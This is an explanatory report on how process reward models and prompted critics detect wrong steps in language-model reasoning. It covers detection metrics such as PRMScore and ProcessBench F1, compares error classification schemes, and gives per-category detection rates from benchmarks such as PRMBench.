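# Types of reasoning error and which of them trained detectors catch

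## Reasoning steps, trained detectors and how detection is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they state an answer. This written work is a chain of reasoning, made up of steps, each a sentence or short paragraph that a reader can judge right or wrong. A chain can go wrong through an arithmetic mistake, a conclusion that does not follow, a misread or omitted condition, an unsupported factual claim, or a plan that could never have worked. Researchers therefore train other models, called detectors here, to find the wrong steps. Developers use the detectors' scores to pick the best of several answers and to reward a model during training, so if a detector regularly misses an error, that error can end up in the chosen answer or the model can be rewarded for making it.

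*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-step solution to the problem of finding the value of 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. Step one correctly states that 5^6431564 is a huge positive integer. Step two uses the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1 to conclude that the expression equals 1. Step three gives 1 as the answer. The rule in step two is true, but it applies when zero is the exponent. Here zero is the base, and the correct answer is 0.

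Where one step ends and the next begins depends partly on formatting. Some models put a blank line after every equation, while others write long paragraphs that contain several steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph held one logically complete step. The placement of these breaks affects every count of steps, because a correct step merged with a wrong one counts as a single wrong step.

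### What goes into a detector and what comes out

A detector receives the problem and the chain, normally without the right answer. The most common type, the process reward model (PRM), returns a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t))

where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every step that scores below it. The choice is not innocent. A higher threshold catches more wrong steps and also flags more correct ones.

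In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use a PRM's score to mean the probability that a step is correct, and note that other researchers use it to mean the probability that the chain will eventually reach a right answer. These probabilities can differ, because a chain with a wrong step may still reach a right answer if the model is likely to notice the mistake and fix it. Which probability a PRM learns depends on how its makers produced the training labels.

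Detectors come in three kinds. A score-only PRM (the literature calls it "discriminative") reads the chain and puts out numbers, with no explanation. A critique-writing PRM (a "generative" one) first writes a check of the step in words and then gives its verdict. Its score often comes from the relative weight that the model puts on the words "yes" and "no" as the verdict:

r_t = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no))

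where q_yes and q_no are the model's raw scores for the two words. The written check makes the verdict easier to inspect, but, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes, it typically raises the cost of training or running the detector.

The third kind, the prompted critic, is a general language model that is instructed to look for errors but has not been trained for that task. In the example above, the small model Qwen3-4B worked this way. It passed step one, wrote of step two that "the logic is backwards", and marked step three wrong because it rested on step two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) both class prompted critics as generative PRMs, since both kinds of detector write before they judge. For a study of missed errors, it is better to keep them apart, because the step labels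 used to train a PRM are an obvious possible cause of its misses, and a prompted critic has not been trained on such labels.

### Three tasks that look like one

A detector can flag the chain about the power of zero as wrong, locate the first wrong step, which is step two, or name the type of error. Even careful people might disagree about the type, because the model may have misread which number was the exponent, or it may have read the problem correctly and applied a rule to a case that the rule does not cover.

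Saying that a chain is wrong is the easiest of these to test because the final answer can serve as a proxy, though a poor one on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5 percent of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8 percent of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

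How well a PRM chooses answers also does little to predict how well it finds errors. In *PRMBench*, a benchmark that sorts errors by type, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) also used PRMs to choose the best of eight candidate answers to problems from two mathematics sets. Math-Shepherd-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose a correct answer about equally often, 74.3 and 73.4 percent of the time, but scored 47.0 and 65.5 at finding wrong steps on the PRMScore scale defined below. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) accordingly holds that accuracy on final answers must come with a step-level score.

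Most detectors don't try to name the type of error. When a benchmark includes a detection rate for arithmetic slips, for example, the people or model that built the benchmark labeled those errors as arithmetic slips. The detector only flagged the steps, and may have done so for a bad reason.

When locating errors, it is unclear how to label the steps after the first one. Suppose a step computes x = 2 where the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but still produce a wrong result, and Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that a later step can also correct the error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts every step after the first error as wrong, but acknowledges that this may not match how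 reasoning actually proceeds. The choice of convention affects a detector's measured performance. If a detector flags only step two of the power-of-zero chain, it has found half of the wrong steps when every step after the first error counts as wrong, and all of them when only the first error does.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate, F1 and PRMScore

Take 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong. A detector flags 20 steps, and 10 of those flags are right.

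| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Correct steps | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Three ratios follow from the table:

- detection rate (also called recall) = flagged wrong steps / all wrong steps = 10/20 = 0.5
- false alarm rate = flagged correct steps / all correct steps = 10/80 = 0.125
- precision = flagged wrong steps / all flagged steps = 10/20 = 0.5

F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

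F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

For the wrong steps this gives 0.5. The same sum also works for the correct steps, with an unflagged step now counting as a hit. Of the 80 unflagged steps 70 are correct, and of the 80 correct steps 70 are unflagged, so both ratios are 0.875 and so is F1. PRMScore is the average of the two F1 values. Song and colleagues give the formula with two weights, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, a second benchmark that sorts errors by type, set both weights to one half:

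PRMScore = 100 × (0.5 × F1 on wrong steps + 0.5 × F1 on correct steps)

The detector in the example scores 68.75. It has missed half of the errors.

With this mix of steps, a detector with no skill would score in the mid-forties. A detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 on wrong steps. On correct steps its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.889, and its PRMScore is 44.4. Tossing a coin at each step would score about 45.1.

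Published results resemble the example. In the tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a PRMScore of 68.2, the best of the openly available PRMs, and flagged 38.7 percent of the wrong steps. GPT-4o, a prompted critic, scored slightly lower at 66.8 but flagged 58.2 percent. It also wrongly flagged 17.1 percent of correct steps, compared with 6.2 percent for the PRM. Someone who wants a list of suspicious steps for a human to check might well prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score, because it catches more of the wrong steps.

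### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate beside it

Suppose a detector flags 15 of 100 chains that contain a certain class of error and 20 of 100 correct chains. Of the 35 flagged chains, 15 are wrong, or 43 percent. Of the 165 unflagged chains, 85 are wrong, or 52 percent. Although the detector catches some errors, a flagged chain is less likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, and a user who trusted the flags would do worse than one who ignored them.

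The general rule is short:

odds that a flagged chain is wrong = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

If the two rates are equal, the flag carries no information, whether both are 5 percent or 95 percent. This applies to steps as well as chains.

Li and colleagues report a real case of this. On their benchmark, Skywork-PRM-7B caught 93.0 percent of the wrong steps and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 42.9 percent. But Skywork's detector also flagged 77.3 percent of the correct steps, compared with 9.2 percent for Qwen's. Roughly 34 percent of the steps in the benchmark are wrong. On these figures, a step flagged by Skywork's detector has roughly a 39 percent chance of being wrong, and a step flagged by Qwen's has about a 71 percent chance.

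Comparing detection rates across classes of error is safer within one detector than between two. Correct steps belong to no error class, so if the threshold is fixed and the chains are of the same sort, one false alarm rate applies to every class. A class with a higher detection rate is then easier for that detector, but the rate must still exceed the false alarm rate to count as detection.

### ProcessBench

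The common yardstick for detectors is ProcessBench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues built. It scores the first-error task. A detector reads a problem and a solution, and returns the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. On a solution with an error only the exact position counts, so flagging the wrong step is as bad as flagging nothing. On a correct solution only −1 counts. The headline figure is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

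ProcessBench F1 = 2 × A_wrong × A_correct / (A_wrong + A_correct)

A detector that locates 60 percent of the errors and passes 90 percent of the correct solutions scores 72. Despite its name, this F1 does not include precision, and unlike PRMScore, it gives 0 to a detector that flags nothing. The benchmark does not label errors by type. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a loose list of what counts as an error but did not require them to record which kind they had found, because they considered classifying the errors intractable.

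The 3,400 solutions come from twelve openly available language models, so the errors are ones that models made themselves. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of solutions because no three of five experts agreed on them. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier, since it excludes errors on which experts cannot agree.

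In the first results, from 2024, the best PRM scored 56.5, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Trained detectors have since closed most of the gap with o1-mini, as the figures from Fan and colleagues show.

| Kind of detector | Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
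| Critique-writing PRM | GenPRM-32B | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Critique-writing PRM | TIPS-Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Prompted critic | GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Prompted critic | Claude-4.7-Opus | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Prompted critic | o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Fan and colleagues developed TIPS and reported the 85.2 result themselves. The three kinds of detector overlap, and a detector's kind does not indicate how good it is. In all six rows, results drop from the easy problems to the hard ones.

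These results are all for mathematics. Fan and colleagues also tested their method on records of AI agents that search the web and use software tools, measuring how often a detector correctly identifies the first error. The 4-billion-parameter model that scored 85.2 on ProcessBench got 49.1 percent right, up from 43.7 percent before training.

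## How classification schemes divide reasoning errors

ProcessBench does not label errors by type, so it cannot show whether detectors find arithmetic slips more easily than misread problems. That comparison needs a classification scheme, and researchers have published several that divide errors differently. The schemes sometimes use the same term for different errors. For example, a "factual error" is a step that gets the problem's own information wrong in one scheme and a step that gets a fact about the world wrong in another. A detection rate for "factual errors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

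Five classes are enough to compare the schemes:

- An arithmetic slip is a calculation or algebraic manipulation carried out wrongly, where the intended operation was the right one.
- An invalid inference is a conclusion that does not follow from the statements offered for it.
- A premise error is a given condition misread or misused, or a needed condition, case or step left out. If the needed item is simply absent from the text, the premise error is an omission.
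- An unsupported factual claim is a statement about the world or a source that is false, invented or without backing.
- A planning error is a wrong choice of method or goal. Its individual steps may all be correct.

### One egg problem, five errors

A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3 for breakfast, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell, and 9 × 2 = 18, so the answer is $18.

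| Class | Flawed solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. That leaves 16 − 7 = 8. 8 × 2 = 16. | $16 |
| Invalid inference | She eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4. Every egg she sells is an egg she did not eat for breakfast. She did not eat 16 − 3 = 13 eggs for breakfast. So she sells 13 eggs. 13 × 2 = 26. | $26 |
| Premise error (omission) | She eats 3 eggs, so 16 − 3 = 13 are left to sell. 13 × 2 = 26. | $26 |
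| Unsupported factual claim | She sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs for 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. Egg sales carry a 10 percent tax, so she makes $16.20. | $16.20 |
| Planning error | 16 × 3 = 48. 48 − 3 = 45. 45 − 4 = 41. 41 × 2 = 82. | $82 |

The planning error is a published trace, and the other four solutions are made up to go with it.

Two different errors lead to $26. In the invalid inference, the chain mentions the 4 baked eggs but then goes from "every egg sold is an egg not eaten for breakfast" to "every egg not eaten for breakfast is sold," which does not follow. In the premise error, the chain never mentions the baked eggs. All its equations are true, and someone who read it without the problem would find no mistake.

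The equations in the planning error are also true. The mistake is the decision to multiply the day's eggs by 3, which the trace doesn't explain. If the trace had opened with "three ducks lay 16 eggs each", the same equations would count as a premise error, because that statement gets wrong what the 3 refers to. So the class of an error can depend on a few words of explanation that a model might leave out.

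### What the schemes sort by

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early scheme, sorts errors mostly by the evidence that exposes them. It identifies nine types of error in chains that language models wrote for five datasets. Arithmetic and grammar errors can show up in a single step, but most of the others appear only when a reader compares the chain with something else. A "factuality" error conflicts with the problem text, while a "hallucination" is irrelevant or wrong information that the problem does not provide. "Coherency" errors are contradictions between steps or a story that does not make sense as a whole, and "repetition" is a step that paraphrases an earlier one. "Redundancy" is information that the answer does not need, and a "missing step" leaves out necessary information. A "commonsense" error is the lack of a fact that everyone is supposed to know, such as that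 all ducks are birds.

One of their examples fits the commonsense type. GPT-3, an early large language model, was asked whether a woman visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish" would be near the Pacific Ocean. It wrote that the market "could be anywhere in the world" and answered that she probably would not. The market is in Seattle, a fact missing from the model's chain of reasoning.

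Golovneva and colleagues also built automatic scores for their types, and the formulas make the role of evidence explicit. They turn every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how well a sentence a matches a text B with sentences b_1, b_2 and so on:

r-align(a → B) = (1 + max_j cos(a, b_j)) / 2

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the value is 1 if some sentence in B points in the same direction as a. The score for missing steps takes each step r_i of a reference solution, looks for its best match in the chain h, and keeps the worst result:

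missing-step score = min_i r-align(r_i → h)

If the reference solution has a step about the 4 baked eggs and the chain has nothing like it, the score should drop. Calculating the score requires a reference solution, which a detector normally does not get. In the egg problem, a careful reader could still notice that the chain never uses the baked eggs, because they are in the problem text. An omission is harder to detect when the missing item is not in the problem either, such as the case x = 0 in a proof that divides by x, because the detector has to work out what a complete argument would contain.

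*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much later benchmark, also sorts errors by evidence but has fewer classes. People marked the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems and assigned it to one of five types. A knowledge-based error brings in incorrect outside knowledge. A factual error contradicts information given in the problem, as when the problem puts John in New York and the step says he is known to live in London. A computational error is a miscalculation. A logical error is a conclusion that cannot be derived from the available information, and "others" covers the rest. To check the first four types, someone would use, respectively, a reference book, the problem statement, a calculator and the argument itself.

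The scheme is easy to apply, but its logical class is very large, covering 65.1 percent of all errors in the benchmark and more than 80 percent in each of the five logic subsets. This is partly due to the choice of problems. The deductive problems come from a dataset whose makers deliberately avoided any need for outside knowledge, and Sun and colleagues found no knowledge-based errors there. In chemistry, however, 46.5 percent of the errors were computational. The class is also large because its definition is broad. A wrong plan, a missing case and a non sequitur can all be logical errors, since each ends in a conclusion that the available information does not support.

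PRMBench combines several principles for classifying errors. Song and colleagues built it by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions so that each contained a particular kind of error, with about 750 test cases for each kind.

| PRMBench category | What belongs in it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Steps that could go without affecting correctness | Effect on the answer |
| Circular logic | A chain that starts at a step and loops back to it | Relation between steps |
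| Counterfactual | A statement that contradicts ground truth or established theory | Content |
| Step contradiction | Two steps that conflict | Relation between steps |
| Domain inconsistency | A statement or theory that holds in other domains or cases but not in this one | Content, and where it applies |
| Confident hallucination | A false statement in an overly confident tone | Tone |
| Missing condition or prerequisite | A needed premise, assumption or condition is absent | Absence |
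| Deception or traps | A subtly altered statement that still looks correct | How hard it is to notice |
| Multi-solution consistency | Different correct solutions to the same problem | Contains no error |

Several of these categories overlap by definition. Song and colleagues describe both domain inconsistency and confident hallucination as special types of counterfactual, but the benchmark reports all three as separate categories. Adding "it is beyond doubt that" to a counterfactual step makes it a confident hallucination. If a detector scores differently on these two categories, the cause could be the tone, the content GPT-4o happened to write, or both. "Deception" can in principle include any class of error, provided the error is well hidden.

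PRMBench treats circular logic as a form of redundancy, in which a chain of reasoning returns to an earlier point. This differs from ordinary usage, where a circular argument assumes its conclusion and so gives no support for it.

Other schemes classify errors mainly by content. The most detailed is in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains from models such as DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length before they answer. The chains cover mathematics, programming, science and general puzzles. Annotators went through each chain in sections, each made up of several steps on one subtask, and wrote an explanation and a correction for each error. He and colleagues derived 8 categories and 23 types of error from these notes. Many of the types name what was wrong, such as a number,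 a unit, a formula, a definition, a data type or a symbol.

Because He and colleagues classified errors that models made without being asked to, their list contains the types that occurred, including some that matter only in code. PRMBench started with the categories and had GPT-4o write errors to fit them. Its labels record the type of error GPT-4o was asked to write, and a reader of the finished step might choose a different label.

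Two schemes sort errors by cause. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) studied why models reason worse in languages other than English. They sorted failed answers to competition problems by whether the model had failed at understanding the problem, knowing the concept, reasoning, calculating or producing usable output. When one model read the problems in nine other languages but reasoned in English, faulty reasoning accounted for 47.6 percent of its failures and unusable output for 0.7 percent. When it also reasoned in those languages, the shares were 34.4 and 11.3 percent. The distinction is useful to developers because endless repetition in Telugu requires a different fix from faulty logic.

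Classifying errors by cause is difficult because the text often doesn't show the cause. Barua and colleagues' example of a comprehension error is computing an area when the question asks for a perimeter. Their example of a conceptual error is using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference. If a problem asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 5 and the chain contains only π × 5² = 78.5, either label fits, because the model could have misread the question or misremembered the formula.

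*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried to control how errors arose by having GPT-5 insert exactly one into each chain of reasoning about an image. Each error was one of four types: visual perception, knowledge deployment, question comprehension or reasoning. Every chain therefore has a known label, but its error has no cause in the usual sense, because GPT-5 wrote what a misreading might look like without misreading anything itself.

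Finally, a scheme can sort faults by their effects. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays long chains as graphs and searches them for five kinds of failure. Three are knowledge errors, logical errors and formal errors (breaches of symbolic rules, from programming syntax to arithmetic). The other two, overthinking and safety failures, can occur even when every step is correct. Overthinking takes time without improving the result, and safety failures include harmful content and leaked private information.

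Whether a scheme counts redundant reasoning as an error can greatly change how well a detector appears to perform. He et al. found that 27 percent of the reasoning in the long chains they studied was redundant. A detector that flagged none of it would miss many errors under a scheme that counts redundancy, but would make no mistake under one that considers only truth and validity.

### How the schemes line up

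In the table below, "gap" means that a scheme has no separate class for an error, and the words after it name the closest fit. The placements follow the published definitions, but some required judgment.

| Scheme | Arithmetic slip | Invalid inference | Premise error | Unsupported factual claim | Planning error | Outside the five, or spread across them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues | Arithmetic | Coherency, in part | Factuality, missing step, commonsense | Hallucination | Gap | Grammar, redundancy, repetition |
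| PRMBench, Song and colleagues | Gap: counterfactual | Step contradiction, in part | Missing condition; domain inconsistency, in part | Counterfactual, confident hallucination | Gap | Redundancy, circular logic, deception, multi-solution consistency |
| DeltaBench, He and colleagues | Numerical, formula, parameter, unit | Reasoning, consistency | Problem misunderstanding, premise, boundary omission | Factual, theorem, definition, hallucination | Strategy | Conceptual misunderstanding, syntax, function, data type, symbol, formatting, reflection, summary, redundancy |
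| LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues | Computational | Logical | Factual; gap for omissions: logical | Knowledge-based | Gap: logical | Others |
| ReasoningLens, Zhang and colleagues | Formal, in part | Logical | Gap | Knowledge | Gap: logical | Overthinking, safety |
| Barua and colleagues | Calculation | Reasoning | Problem comprehension | Conceptual | Gap: reasoning | Output generation |
| MMErroR, Shi and colleagues | Gap | Reasoning | Question comprehension, visual perception; reasoning for missing premises | Knowledge deployment | Gap | None |

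Arithmetic errors have the most consistent definition across schemes. Four of the seven have a class for them with roughly the same meaning, and ReasoningLens groups them with syntax and formatting errors. In PRMBench, a wrong sum qualifies as counterfactual because it contradicts ground truth, and one of the counterfactual cases that Song and colleagues print does contain steps that break the rules of computation. But the category also includes outdated theories and false assumptions, so a PRMBench score for counterfactual steps does not measure arithmetic alone.

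Planning errors are the type these schemes separate least clearly. Only DeltaBench names them, as "strategy error", defined as an inappropriate choice of approach, but it makes this one of four types within a larger category of logical errors. Zhang and colleagues put flawed strategies and incoherent inference steps in the same class, and Barua and colleagues define a reasoning error as either an invalid inference or an "incorrect plan built from correct concepts". Published results by category usually average planning errors with other logical errors, so they are little help in estimating how often detectors catch errors like the one in the egg trace that ends in $82.

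Classification schemes differ in where they put omissions. ROSCOE and PRMBench each have a class for them. In LSR-Ben they have to count as logical errors, and MMErroR puts "missing premises" in its reasoning class with logical fallacies. DeltaBench covers only one kind, "boundary omission", which is the failure to consider edge cases or limits.

The same name can refer to different errors in different schemes. "Factuality" in ROSCOE and "factual error" in LSR-Ben both concern the information given in the problem, and this report counts both as premise errors. "Factual error" in DeltaBench concerns established facts and constants, so this report counts it as an unsupported factual claim. DeltaBench's "premise error" is an invalid assumption made during the reasoning. It is narrower than this report's premise error class and does not include misreading the problem.

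### Hard cases

A theorem used outside its conditions can fall into almost any class. Suppose a triangle has sides of 5 and 6 with an angle of 60 degrees between them, and the problem asks for the square of the third side. The right value is 31. A chain applies the Pythagorean theorem, which holds only for right-angled triangles, and gets 5² + 6² = 61. It might introduce that equation in different ways:

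- "By Pythagoras, c² = 5² + 6²." The chain never checks for a right angle, so this is a premise error, specifically an omission.
- "The triangle is right-angled, so c² = 5² + 6²." This misstates a given condition and is also a premise error, but the mistake is now visible in the text.
- "In every triangle, c² = a² + b²." This presents a false statement as an established result, so it is an unsupported factual claim.
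- "In right-angled triangles c² = a² + b². This is a triangle. So c² = 5² + 6²." Both premises are true and the conclusion does not follow from them, so this is an invalid inference.

The published schemes also differ on how to classify the first of these. In He and colleagues' scheme, it is a theorem error, which covers wrong application as well as wrong recall. It fits three of Song and colleagues' categories: domain inconsistency, because the theorem holds elsewhere; counterfactual, which explicitly includes leaving out a theory's critical constraints; and missing prerequisite. LSR-Ben counts an error as knowledge-based only if the outside knowledge is incorrect. The Pythagorean theorem is correct, so "logical error" seems the better fit, though an annotator could easily decide otherwise.

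If the chain prices the eggs at $3 each, it has misread a given condition, which is a premise error. ROSCOE and LSR-Ben both have a class for this, while ReasoningLens has none. Errors are harder to classify when a number changes partway through a chain. Suppose the chain correctly finds that 9 eggs are left and then writes 6 × 2 = 12. The problem was read correctly and the equation is true. Multiplying the remaining eggs by the price was also the right step, but the number of eggs was wrong, so "arithmetic slip" is the closest of the five classes. The error could count as a parameter or consistency error in DeltaBench, and as a step contradiction in PRMBench. A detector that checks only whether each equation balances would miss it.

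How a false lemma is classified depends on where the reasoning chain got it, a lemma being an intermediate result that the rest of a proof relies on. For example, the claim that the sum of two primes is always even is false, because 2 + 3 is odd. If the chain presents the claim as well known, it is an unsupported factual claim. If the chain generalizes from 3 + 5, 5 + 7 and 7 + 11, it is an invalid inference. If the chain derives the claim from the fact that two odd numbers have an even sum and the assumption that all primes are odd, the inference is valid and the error is one step earlier, in that assumption.

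A step that inherits an error from an earlier one is also hard to classify. In the egg solution with the arithmetic slip, a later step correctly doubles the wrong count of 8 eggs. No error type fits the doubling, and calling it a second arithmetic slip would count one mistake twice. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by labeling only the first error, as ProcessBench does.

PRMBench instead assigns a category to each whole test case, and a case has 2.1 wrong steps on average. In the counterfactual example mentioned above, six steps in a row count as wrong. Some wrong steps in a case may contain the error that the category names, while others may only follow from it. The detection rate for a category combines both kinds of step, and one kind may be harder to detect than the other.

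### How well people agree on the type

The fuzzy definitions would matter less if annotators settled such cases the same way. There is little evidence on whether they do, and much of it comes from material after the researchers had removed difficult cases.

The clearest measurement comes from Shi and colleagues, who gave human experts reasoning chains with one known error and asked them to choose its type from four options. The two human scores they report are 76.2 and 89.5 percent correct, compared with about 23 percent for random choice. The best of the twelve models they tested reached 66.7 percent.

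Those cases were also unusually clear, because reviewers had rejected any chain that was incoherent, had the wrong type or could plausibly belong to more than one type. Of the 10,000 original chains, 3,929 passed the first round of review, 3,148 passed all three rounds and 1,997 passed a further quality check. The published counts do not separate the reasons for rejection, so the number of ambiguous chains cannot be determined from them. Still, experts would probably do worse than 76 to 90 percent on unfiltered errors.

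Two other figures from the same study look like direct measures of agreement and are hard to use. One is an "observed agreement" of 97.19 percent. This is the share of chains that passed the third round of review after surviving the second, 3,148 out of 3,239, and says little about whether two people would independently pick the same type. The other is a Cohen's kappa of 0.796 on 300 samples. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

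κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected from guessing. A value near 0.8 is high. But Shi and colleagues do not say whether the raters were judging error types, the quality of the chains or both.

The best figures for natural errors come from Sun and colleagues, who had three people mark each solution. The share of solutions on which all three agreed ranged from 72.0 percent for mixed logical problems to 92.1 percent for inductive ones. These figures do not separate agreement on the type of error from agreement on which step was wrong. They also reflect up to two rounds of discussion, in which annotators who disagreed saw each other's labels and reasons and could change their answers. Sun and colleagues dropped a solution if all three still gave different answers. This procedure improves the labels, but the figures do not show how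 much the annotators disagreed at first.

In the remaining checks, people reviewed a label that had already been assigned instead of choosing one. Song and colleagues had five volunteers review a tenth of PRMBench. The volunteers judged whether each altered solution was plausible, whether it was really wrong, and whether the error suited its category, and over 92 percent of the cases passed this combined test. Barua and colleagues used a language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to assign their error types and had native speakers review 20 answers in each of four languages. They report high agreement but give no figure. A reviewer may well accept the label "counterfactual" for a step with a missing constraint, but might have accepted "missing condition" just as readily.

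Some of this disagreement comes from the rule that each error gets a single label. Another solution to the egg problem computes 16 − 3 = 12 and then 12 × 2 = 24. It leaves out the baked eggs and also subtracts incorrectly. Barua and colleagues assign one label per answer, for the most critical mistake, and define a calculation error as one made "despite a correct setup and plan". The setup here is incorrect, so the subtraction doesn't count as a calculation error under their definition, though it looks like one. An annotator who labels the first wrong step would more likely mark 16 − 3 = 12 as an arithmetic error, because the omission has no line of its own.

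The choice of category affects the detection rates. Suppose a detector can check subtraction but can't notice missing conditions, and it flags 16 − 3 = 12. If the benchmark files this case under premise errors instead of arithmetic, the flag counts as a premise error caught, and the detector appears to have an ability it lacks.

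## Detection rates by error class in three benchmarks

PRMBench, LSR-Ben and *MedPRMBench* all label individual steps and break results down by type of error. *MedPRMBench* is by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ProcessBench. The three benchmarks have little else in common. PRMBench contains errors that a language model inserted into correct mathematics, while LSR-Ben contains errors that models made themselves in science and logic. *MedPRMBench* contains errors inserted into medical reasoning, and it comes with a detector trained on errors of the same kind. If detectors show the same weakness on all three, the way one benchmark was built is unlikely to be the cause.

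### Injected errors in mathematics

PRMBench dates from January 2025 and has 6,216 test cases, based on correct solutions from PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions with step labels. Song and colleagues tested 25 models, including 14 openly available PRMs. Three volunteers judged 450 cases and had an overall PRMScore of 83.8. Their scores in the eight categories that contain errors ranged from 80.2 to 86.1, so no category was much harder than the rest for people.

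The PRMs did far worse, and their results vary more by category. Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing, but 50 is the highest score that guessing can reach. A detector that flags steps at random gets its highest PRMScore when the share of steps it flags equals the share that are wrong, and that score is 50 whatever the share is.

In the table, each pair of numbers is a detection rate followed by a false alarm rate, in percent.

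| Error category | Average PRMScore, 14 open PRMs | Average of 12 open PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 50.5 | 17.7 / 15.0 | 5.4 / 2.6 | 70.4 / 33.5 |
| Circular logic | 52.9 | 29.2 / 22.3 | 22.8 / 5.7 | 66.2 / 34.6 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 28.6 / 19.3 | 24.1 / 6.2 | 34.7 / 11.2 |
| Domain inconsistency | 56.3 | 38.6 / 23.2 | 58.7 / 9.9 | 80.4 / 18.7 |
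| Step contradiction | 58.1 | 40.6 / 19.9 | 54.5 / 8.4 | 74.3 / 15.7 |
| Deception | 59.5 | 37.5 / 17.8 | 44.3 / 6.1 | 39.3 / 9.5 |
| Counterfactual (false statement) | 61.5 | 42.3 / 18.9 | 50.6 / 6.8 | 55.4 / 11.2 |
| Confident hallucination | 64.2 | 51.5 / 17.0 | 64.1 / 5.7 | 56.5 / 9.6 |

The averages over 12 detectors exclude the two Skywork detectors because their published results conflict. For false statements, Skywork-PRM-7B has a PRMScore of 69.4 in the main results, but in the appendix it scores 36.7 and flags about three-quarters of the correct steps. The main results and the appendix also conflict in three other categories.

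On average, the PRMs flag redundant steps hardly more often than correct ones, but they flag confident hallucinations three times as often as correct steps. Ranking the categories by the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate gives the same order as ranking them by PRMScore.

The match matters because PRMScore alone is an unreliable way to compare categories. It depends on the share of steps that are wrong, which is about 12 percent for confident hallucinations and 27 percent for circular logic. A detector with a detection rate of 40 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent in both categories would score 56.5 on confident hallucinations and 60.2 on circular logic, even though it is no better at finding circular logic.

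Some of the apparent difference between error types may be due to where the errors occur. Song and colleagues found that PRMs catch errors more often when they come later in a chain, and the categories with early errors mostly have low scores. The first wrong step is at position 4.9 on average for circular logic, 6.2 for missing conditions and 6.8 for domain inconsistency, compared with 11.4 for confident hallucinations.

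Comparing PRMs with GPT-4o helps to separate the two explanations, because Song and colleagues found that the proprietary models they tested performed about equally well at all positions. GPT-4o catches domain inconsistencies more often than confident hallucinations, while the average PRM does the opposite. But GPT-4o's detection rate is still lowest for missing conditions, at 34.7 percent. Position may well explain why confident hallucinations look so easy for PRMs, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason missing conditions look hard.

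Redundant steps are usually true, so detection rates for them reflect what each detector treats as an error more than its ability to find false steps. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM accepts almost all of them. GPT-4o catches 70.4 percent of them but also flags a third of the steps that the solution needs.

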